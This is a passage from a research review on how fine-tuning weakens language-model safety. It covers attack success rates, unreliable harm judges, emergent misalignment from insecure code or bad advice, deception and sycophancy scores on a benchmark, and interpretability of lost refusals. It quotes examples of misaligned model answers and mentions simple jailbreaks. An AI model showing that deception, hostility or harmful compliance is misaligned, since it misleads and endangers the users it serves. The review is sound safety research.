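They also qualify Qi and colleagues' finding about epochs. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the attack success rate stayed high however long training lasted. At a lower rate, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% as training continued, with no loss of quality on MT-Bench. A developer who finds damage after one epoch might therefore reduce it by training longer, but only if the learning rate is low.

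Joshi and colleagues' findings on general skills also support a lower learning rate. The evidence on batch size is less consistent, because Kim's safer runs used larger batches, while Joshi and colleagues' gentler tool-use run combined a lower learning rate with a smaller batch.

Kim and colleagues reduced the damage further by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t$$

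Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after update $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $m$ is a number just below 1. If the average starts at the original model, that model's share of the average after $t$ updates is $m^t$. With $m=0.999$, its share after 500 updates is 61%. The averaged model therefore stays close to the original while including part of the change from training. It had an attack success rate of about 3%, and the method needed no safety data.

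These percentages come from keyword matching, which treats an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The method can miss an unsafe answer that apologises and then complies, and it counts confused replies as unsafe. After He and colleagues trained a model on the whole of Dolly, its attack success rate was 60.7% by keyword matching but 44.8% when GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The remaining 4.62% may therefore be an overestimate. Still, He and colleagues measured only 0.2% by keyword matching for Llama-2-7B-Chat before any fine-tuning, so better settings reduced the damage but did not fully remove it.

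### Six training objectives

Another possibility is that the SFT loss itself is at fault. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared it with five alternatives:

- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.
- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** adds a similar comparison to the SFT loss.
- **Conditional fine-tuning** labels examples as safe or unsafe with a marker in the prompt, then uses a marker when the model is in service.
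- **Inoculation prompting** adds to some training prompts an instruction that asks for unwanted behaviour.
- **KL-regularised fine-tuning** penalises the model for drifting from a reference model.

They trained five small and medium-sized models with LoRA, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of data. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. They then asked for harmful content using five simple jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play an unrestricted assistant.

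Vennemeyer's group reports as its main finding that the objectives are about equally safe at small budgets but diverge at larger ones. It says SFT and DPO become steadily more vulnerable as training continues, while ORPO and KL regularisation greatly limit the increase. Its own averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only partly support this. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over all attacks and budgets.

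| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

In mathematics, the KL-regularised models were the most vulnerable and the SFT models the second safest. The 95% confidence intervals for their averages, 9.9 to 13.1 and 7.3 to 9.7, do not overlap. Averages over all budgets could hide a late divergence, but if the methods start out alike and SFT deteriorates fastest, SFT should have one of the highest averages. The paper's most prominent graph covers a single jailbreak, which might explain part of the discrepancy, but Vennemeyer's group make the same claim about the average over several. On the other three tasks, the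 averages for the six objectives differ by at most 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical average.

The KL penalty was also very weak. The correct loss is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

with $\lambda$ above zero, so that drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raises the loss. The published formula has a minus sign, which would reward drift, although this may be only a printing error. With the reported $\lambda$ of 0.001, a divergence of 1 adds just 0.001 to the loss, about as much as a single target token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.999. The experiment therefore reveals little about what a strong penalty would do.

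ORPO's advantage in mathematics is hard to interpret for a different reason. DPO and ORPO were also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as the same for every objective. ORPO may have done better because it was trained on examples of what to avoid. The pairs alone were not enough, since DPO was no safer than SFT in mathematics, but a fair test would also train SFT on the safe answers. ORPO also solved fewer problems than inoculation prompting at a similar attack success rate. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO solved 60.0% of problems with an attack success rate of 8.7%, while inoculation prompting solved 73.5% with a rate of 9.3%.

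Vennemeyer's group also found that, after 400,000 tokens or more of correct mathematics, models trained with SFT agreed more often with statements expressing narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no clear change, while those trained with inoculation prompting changed about as much as the SFT models. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed largely stable, so this was not a general decline in behaviour.

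### Incoherent answers scored as harmful

All these studies depend on a judge to recognise harmful answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* how badly such judging can fail. They used LoRA to train two Llama and two Qwen chat models for five epochs on tasks with checkable answers, so they could choose settings and checkpoints by accuracy, as a developer would. The tasks included GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), BoolQ (reading questions with true-or-false answers) and ARC (multiple-choice school science, answered with a single letter).

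They then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked as unsafe. The result for each fine-tuned model is from the version with the highest task accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
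| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

The two highest figures come from Qwen models trained on ARC, and they are misleading because much of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of the ability to write a normal answer. Many of these models' answers to unsafe questions were a single letter. Replying "C" to a request for bomb-making instructions doesn't help anyone make a bomb, yet Llama Guard marked many such replies as unsafe, probably because they looked nothing like its training data. For Qwen 4B, the average harm score rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model.

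Such a model may still have lost its refusals, however. If someone rewrote a dangerous question as multiple choice, a single-letter answer might be useful to them. Vishnubhotla's group therefore recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, and suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the fine-tuning task.

By contrast, Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3-8B on 42,000 one-token answers about whether a conversation involved cyber harm, and the model's scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro did not fall. They prompted the model to reply with only one digit, so it may have learned to give one-token answers only when told to. Their general-capability comparison did not test refusals.

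Incoherent answers can also make a defence look better than it is. The defence SafeLoRA adjusts the LoRA update using the difference in weights between a base model and its aligned version. For Qwen 4B trained on ARC, the safest SafeLoRA version reduced the share of answers marked unsafe from 48.7% to 4.5%. But SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so some of this drop may only be due to the classifier making fewer mistakes. On Science10k, where incoherence was not the problem, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen 8B gave more unsafe answers than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate.

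### Results that change with the test

Even when a model's answers are coherent, safety tests can disagree. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. Results also depended on the judge. For models trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla's group compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with a classifier that checks only whether the model complied. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a dangerous question with a safe explanation instead of a refusal. For Llama 1B, harmfulness fell between the first epoch and the fifth, while compliance rose overall.

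Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Choosing the data at random has a similar effect. When He and colleagues trained on 100 random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate averaged 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points across five runs. Differences of one or two points, like those among most of the six objectives or among Pandey's harmless datasets, are therefore weak evidence unless they persist across repeated runs and several tests. The rise from 0.3% to 16.1% that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2 is much harder to dismiss as noise.

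Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually rose during the first two epochs and then fell. Apart from the misleading ARC result for Qwen, both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they began, and Qwen 4B, which had started with many unsafe answers, became safer. This agrees with Kim's finding that longer training at a low learning rate can reduce the damage. Qi's single-epoch runs may therefore have stopped near the worst point, although they used different models and trained all the weights.

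The recovery still has no agreed explanation, and it may not extend to deliberate attacks. Vishnubhotla's questions were unsafe but were not designed to get around the model's refusals. The jailbreak scores of Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model may have become easier to trick even if it still refuses direct requests.

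## Experiments on narrow harmful data and broad misalignment

A model trained on a narrow set of bad answers can start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions, as well as stop refusing harmful requests. Many groups have reproduced this effect, called emergent misalignment, but they disagree about how common it is and why a model trained only to write bad code, for example, develops a general tendency to do harm.

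### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. Their dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python. Each answer contained code with a security flaw, which the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on these examples, the researchers asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

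A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but Betley and colleagues had selected those questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure better indicates how often the model gives misaligned answers, although many later studies have used the eight questions.

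Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The teaching control is more informative because its answers were identical to those in the harmful dataset. Models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the harmful dataset, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), so they had learned the task.

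Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind flawed code affects whether training on it causes broad misalignment. An assistant that slips such code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, but one that gives it to a teacher who wants it need not be. On this account, the model learns from the examples what sort of assistant would have written them.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, complicates this conclusion. The researchers trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset, and the copies behaved well when asked the eight questions in the usual way. But when each question was wrapped in a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the request was "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One answer to a question about gender roles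 said that women belong in the kitchen. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the message, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching dataset reached only 0.3%. The teaching purpose stated in the training data had therefore restricted where GPT-4.1 misbehaved without fully preventing it. The model may have learned to associate the bad behaviour with talk of teaching.

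Training data can cause broad misalignment without containing harmful answers if the answers together imply a harmful character. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These answers shared an unusual format, and the training mixture also included 3,000 ordinary examples. When prompted in the unusual format, GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses and answered 11% of general questions in a misaligned way. No single answer was dangerous, so the model must have generalised from what the answers had in common.

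### How this differs from lost refusals

A model can become broadly misaligned even if it was never trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no such training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their test of misalignment because it behaved badly in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o, so safety training had neither protected the ordinary model nor made it more susceptible.

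In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern after training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to the eight ordinary questions, but its behaviour on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, did not change strongly. A developer who tested only for refusals could have missed the harmful answers to ordinary questions.

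The two kinds of damage can still occur together. Springer and colleagues also trained models on risky financial advice, and those models gave much more harmful answers to dangerous requests. Springer's group used smaller models and higher learning rates than Rao's group, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

### Bad advice on other subjects

Models trained on insecure code often give confused answers to general questions, which is one reason the dataset is awkward for studying broad misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues created datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In its summary of earlier work, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on these datasets were more often misaligned and more coherent than models trained on insecure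 code.

Turner's group also produced broad misalignment in smaller open models by training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which shows that the effect requires neither a very large model nor a large update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 trainable parameters. Rao and colleagues reproduced the result with this set-up in a 14-billion-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues tested eight more subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions with three answers each: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment for every subject, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested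 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the judge classified as incoherent and did not count.

Human-written data have given less consistent results. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on such data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers did more harm, but both sets caused broad misalignment, so good answers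 are not always a harmless control. One of the study's two scores also falls when an answer is confused, so some of the apparent misalignment may be a decline in quality.

### Why a model learns the general behaviour

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general. Both solutions can produce the same loss because it is computed only on medical questions.

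In 2026, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues summarise the measures behind this finding as efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low training loss with a small change to the weights, and stable if small disturbances to the weights barely raise that loss.

A variation on the earlier two-weight model shows why efficiency matters. Let $g$ be the strength of a general harmful tendency and $m$ the strength of one that applies only to medicine. Suppose that a change in the general tendency has three times as much effect on the answer, so that the harmfulness $h$ of an answer is

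$$h_{\text{medical}} = 3g + m, \qquad h_{\text{other}} = 3g$$

Both weights start at 0, and fitting the training data requires $h_{\text{medical}} = 10$. Gradient descent changes $g$ three times as fast as $m$ and ends at $g = 3$, $m = 1$. Harmfulness on all other subjects is then 9, although the data contained nothing about them. The purely medical solution, $g = 0$ and $m = 10$, fits the data just as well, but it is 10 away from the start, while the solution gradient descent finds is 3.16 away.

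The factor of three is an assumption, and the explanation depends on something similar being true of real models. Pretraining on human writing may have already given the model a representation of malicious characters, which fine-tuning may strengthen more easily than it can build a new rule about medicine. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) similarly describes Soligo's result as showing that a broad change of persona is the easier solution.

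Experiments with reinforcement learning give this idea some support. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on subjects such as health and car maintenance, and in many runs the model became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and, unlike an example answer, has no malicious tone or wording to copy, so the model must have found the general behaviour by itself. Wang's group infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because a suitable representation already exists, and they report features inside GPT-4o that seem to serve as one.

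### Training loss and early stopping

If the general solution is easier, changing the path of training might not be enough to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it at intervals, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it. They looked for any run that was clearly better aligned than another with equal or lower training loss.

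They did not find one. On a set of 24 questions, some runs seemed up to 17 points better on a 100-point scale than runs with higher losses. With 320 questions, the largest such difference was about 2 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Across their wider experiments, lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. But the search was limited, because all the schedules used the same narrow data and many ended at similar losses. A narrow solution could still exist that none of these schedules would reach.

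Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about avoiding the problem. They trained 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did significantly worse than their secure-code copies in both training runs. Three other models did significantly worse in one run, and seven in neither. GPT-4o also showed the effect.

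The affected open models lost alignment only after they had learned most of the task. After 8 of 40 updates, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93.3% of the insecure-coding skill but showed no significant loss of alignment. Across all seven affected runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint preserved 93% of the skill on average (range 75% to 100%). OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide the checkpoints needed to do this with GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This reduced the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the task performance.

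This delay is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the efficiency argument, in which the general tendency should grow alongside the narrow skill. One explanation is that the skill score reaches its ceiling while the loss is still falling. Training could then keep changing the weights just to make the model more confident, as in the earlier log-odds example. The test of 240 sentences could also easily have missed a small shift, since a checkpoint counted as safe if its alignment was not significantly worse than the control's.

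Early stopping worked much less well with bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned after training on it, and on average the misalignment appeared when they had learned only 38.6% of the task. Stopping early enough to avoid it always left less than 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because questions about harm and safety are close in meaning to reckless medical advice.

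The evidence on model size is also mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the harm from training on insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. In the code experiments, the correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship among eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, but none was large enough to test that pattern. In both studies, insecure code had little effect on smaller models by the usual measure. In the Domingues study, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions after training on insecure code averaged 0.00 across the eight models.

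### Similarity between the training data and the test

Part of the difference between insecure code and bad advice comes from the format of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a new format but kept the content the same. For example, they changed a question about taste in music into a request to complete a function called `preferred_music_style()`, which returned the original answer as text. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which the assistant recommended the flawed code and dismissed the safer version as fussy. Data formatted as code caused less broad misalignment than data formatted as advice, and changing the format cut the effect by 52.5% on average. The usual test questions are conversational and look much more like requests for advice than for code.

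Li's group then tried to predict which questions would bring out harmful answers. They took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' conversations, after filtering for ones that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from the average for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

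That figure overstates how well the method would predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. For the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives the model more opportunity to answer harmfully. They found no strong link between closeness to the training data and open-endedness for insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

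Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's topic from its task. They wrote bad answers for three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), then trained a model on one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to other topics with the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. A model trained to be a bad medical tutor would therefore be a greater risk as a finance tutor than as a summariser of medical texts. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

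Summaries may offer fewer opportunities for harm, so Askin's group repeated the test in an artificial setting where neither answer was good or bad. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences of symbols. In one task, the "aligned" answer was the last item in the sequence and the "misaligned" answer was the first. After they trained the model to switch answers for one task and topic, the switch again spread more easily between topics than between tasks. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the content being harmful. The result also makes emergent misalignment look more like ordinary generalisation from a small dataset than a special weakness of alignment training.

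### LoRA rank and images

Similarity to the training data may also explain a result from a model that accepts both pictures and text. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that each paired a question about a photograph of a face with a racially stereotyped answer. They then tested it on 250 questions about everyday images and 150 text-only prompts, all unrelated to the training subject. For each prompt, a judge scored three answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst score.

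| LoRA rank | Questions with images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |

These are average severity scores, so 70.71 does not mean that 71% of the answers were misaligned. At rank 8, the model looked almost unharmed on the text-only test. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can greatly underestimate the damage to such models. This is a reasonable warning for developers who fine-tune on images, but the results don't show that images are inherently more dangerous than text, because every training example included an image and the two sets of test questions also differed in content.

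*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers another explanation of emergent misalignment, attributing it to LoRA itself. It argues that because LoRA restricts the update, the model has little room to build task-specific features and instead amplifies a character it already represents. If so, a higher rank should allow a narrower solution and reduce the misalignment.

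Gulati and Raval found instead that misalignment rose with rank before levelling off at 71.38 for rank 256. This is evidence against the LoRA explanation, but it isn't conclusive. All the models trained on the same number of examples at the same learning rate, so the higher-rank models may have learned the harmful answers more thoroughly. A better test would compare different ranks and full fine-tuning at the same training loss.

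Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 for a model trained on data that was only 10% harmful. This matches the rank-8 score exactly, including the margin of error. One of the figures may be a mistake, so the claim that so little harmful data does so much damage needs checking.

### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

Most of these studies reduce misalignment to a single number, which can hide large differences in what the models do. EMERGE, a benchmark from Domingues and colleagues, measures eight behaviours separately with 3,202 test items in all. The researchers removed items on the same subject as the training data. For example, a request for malware would not count as evidence of broad misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

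If $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ before fine-tuning and $r'_b$ the rate afterwards, the score is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

This expresses the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. The table shows the average over 13 harmful datasets for four of the eight models.

| Behaviour | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.730 | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.001 |
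| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.438 | 0.223 | 0.116 | 0.011 |
| Deception | 0.641 | 0.408 | 0.587 | 0.425 |
| Dangerous content | 0.643 | 0.172 | 0.083 | 0.032 |
| Hostility to humanity | 0.462 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.066 |
| Abusive content | 0.644 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Discrimination | 0.698 | 0.245 | 0.207 | 0.014 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.176 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
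| Overall | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.220 | 0.079 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B had similar overall scores, but dangerous content increased twice as much in Qwen, and deception increased much more in Gemma. Gemma-4-31B seems resistant overall, but it scored 0.425 for deception, compared with at most 0.066 for any other behaviour.

Before any fine-tuning, the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the deception items, which leaves little room for an increase. For Gemma-4-31B, a score of 0.425 would correspond to a rise of about 13 to 23 percentage points, compared with more than 40 points for a behaviour that started near zero. The judges also use reference answers to assess deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination, so a model that has only lost knowledge can look worse on all four.

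A single rate is still useful for measuring how much a model has changed overall. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the rate on Betley's eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average EMERGE score. The rate is much less useful for identifying which behaviours have changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, the largest gap on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance variation in the test items would produce. Deception accounted for most of the largest gaps.

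The single rate can also rank datasets misleadingly. Training on wrong financial advice gave a rate of 0.18 on the eight questions and training on a dataset of sycophantic answers gave 0.17, but the sycophantic data caused more than twice the average shift on EMERGE. Insecure code and one dataset of bad mathematics answers both had a rate of 0.00, yet the code raised the discrimination score by 0.18 and the mathematics answers raised the deception score by 0.31.

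## Evidence from inside fine-tuned models

A model that stops refusing after fine-tuning may have lost what it learned about refusing, or may have kept it but stopped acting on it. Developers might be able to restore the behaviour with a few examples if it was only overridden, but would have to teach it again if it was erased. The model's answers alone rarely show which has happened, so researchers have compared models' weights and activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt) before and after fine-tuning.

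### How 100 harmless examples break refusals

Guo and colleagues make the most detailed case that refusals survive but are overridden. They made two safer versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000. These versions refused all of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 Alpaca instructions for five epochs, at a fairly aggressive learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The attack success rate against Llama rose to 85.7% for the version trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% for the version trained on about 10,000. Against Qwen, it rose to 72.4% and 67.5%.

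They describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. In the versions with 256 safety examples, Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.0 to 70.9, while Llama's fell from 66.5 to 52.5. Some of Llama's lost refusals could therefore be part of a broader loss of ability.

Some earlier researchers, including He and colleagues, blame examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo's group tested this on Llama by training it on the 100 least conflicting Alpaca examples, selected by two methods. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

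| Starting model | Random 100 | Least conflicting, method 1 | Least conflicting, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding conflict reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons but never came close to preventing it. This is weaker evidence against the conflict explanation than it looks, because Guo and colleagues describe method 1 as comparing each example only with a harmful gradient. Another team, He and colleagues, could identify relatively harmless examples only when they also subtracted a gradient for safe answers, so the same correction might have found such examples here.

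### Sharpness before and after fine-tuning

To find where the damage occurs, Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher information for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 science questions paired with correct answers. They define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive these responses are to weight changes in the direction that affects them most.

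Extra safety training reduced the model's sharpness for refusals about 100-fold across most layers. After fine-tuning on the harmless instructions, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose near the output. In the final layer's down-projection, a matrix that writes the layer's results back into the model's running state, it rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and only 1.2 for science questions.

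This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' theory that alignment depends on a few sharply curved directions. Both groups find that a few directions account for much of the sensitivity, but a flatter aligned model should be harder to damage. Under the quadratic formula, if the sensitivity is 100 times lower, a weight change must be ten times as large to do the same harm. The findings are compatible if sensitivity grows during fine-tuning.

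The way sharpness was measured may also explain part of the pattern. The estimate squares the gradient of the refusal's log probability, and this gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable. With only two possible tokens, raising the refusal's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the gradient with respect to the log-odds from 0.1 to 0.01, and its square by a factor of 100. Guo and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from the same 10,000 examples used for safety training, so the model had probably learned those refusals very well. Measured sharpness would then rise again once those refusals became less probable, which would make the rise a symptom of lost refusals as much as a cause. This doesn't readily explain why the rise occurred only near the output.

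If sharpness near the output is the problem, methods that limit it should protect refusals. The researchers tried LoRA and a form of sharpness-aware training (ASAM), which looks for weights where small disturbances barely raise the loss. These are the attack success rates for the models with 10,000 safety examples:

| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
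| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 59.6 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 57.6 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 42.1 | 49.4 | 24.5 | 34.2 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

LoRA protected refusals well on the small dataset and less well on the large one. Sharpness-aware training helped Llama only modestly, even with 100 examples. Training on the large dataset also took roughly 50 times as many weight updates, so the results don't show whether the extra data or the longer training weakened the protection.

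### Reading and copying internal states

A Transformer keeps a running state for each token, and every layer adds to it. The logit lens reads this state partway through by applying the model's final output step early, which shows the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Guo and colleagues used it just before the first token of the answer and subtracted the score of the strongest compliance token from that of the strongest refusal token.

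In the aligned model, the refusal score moved ahead of the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, as one would expect if a stronger compliance signal overrode refusal. However, some of the refusal signal might come from pretraining, as does the harmfulness signal that probes can find in models with no alignment training. A comparison with such a model would help show how much of the signal comes from alignment.

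The logit lens only observes, so the researchers also intervened with a technique named activation patching. They copied the state at the first answer position from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. If $m$ is the difference between the refusal and compliance scores, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{receiver}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{receiver}}}$$

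An effect of 1 means the patch transferred the whole difference. The effect grew with depth and reached 0.969 at the final layer. Copying in the opposite direction made the aligned model favour compliance.

The experiment can't establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the final layer is the main cause of the change. Only the output step follows the final layer, so copying the state there copies nearly the whole decision, wherever in the network it arose. Patching early layers has a weak effect partly because later layers can still use the unpatched states of the prompt's other tokens. The growth of the effect with depth suggests that later layers still influence the outcome, but it doesn't show that the final layer is the main cause.

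Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, copied states from pretrained base models into the chat models built on them, replacing the states of every token and continuing to do so as the answer was generated. In Llama-2-7B, copying the states about 31% of the way through the network moved the refusal rate halfway to the base model's level. The same shift occurred at 75% of the depth in Qwen2.5-7B and 88% in Tülu 3 8B. Llama-2-7B refused 28% of requests after receiving the base model's states, but 98% when random noise of the same size was added instead. The drop in refusals therefore depended on the content of the copied states and not just on the disturbance, although many of the patched Llama-2 answers beyond about 31% depth were unusable.

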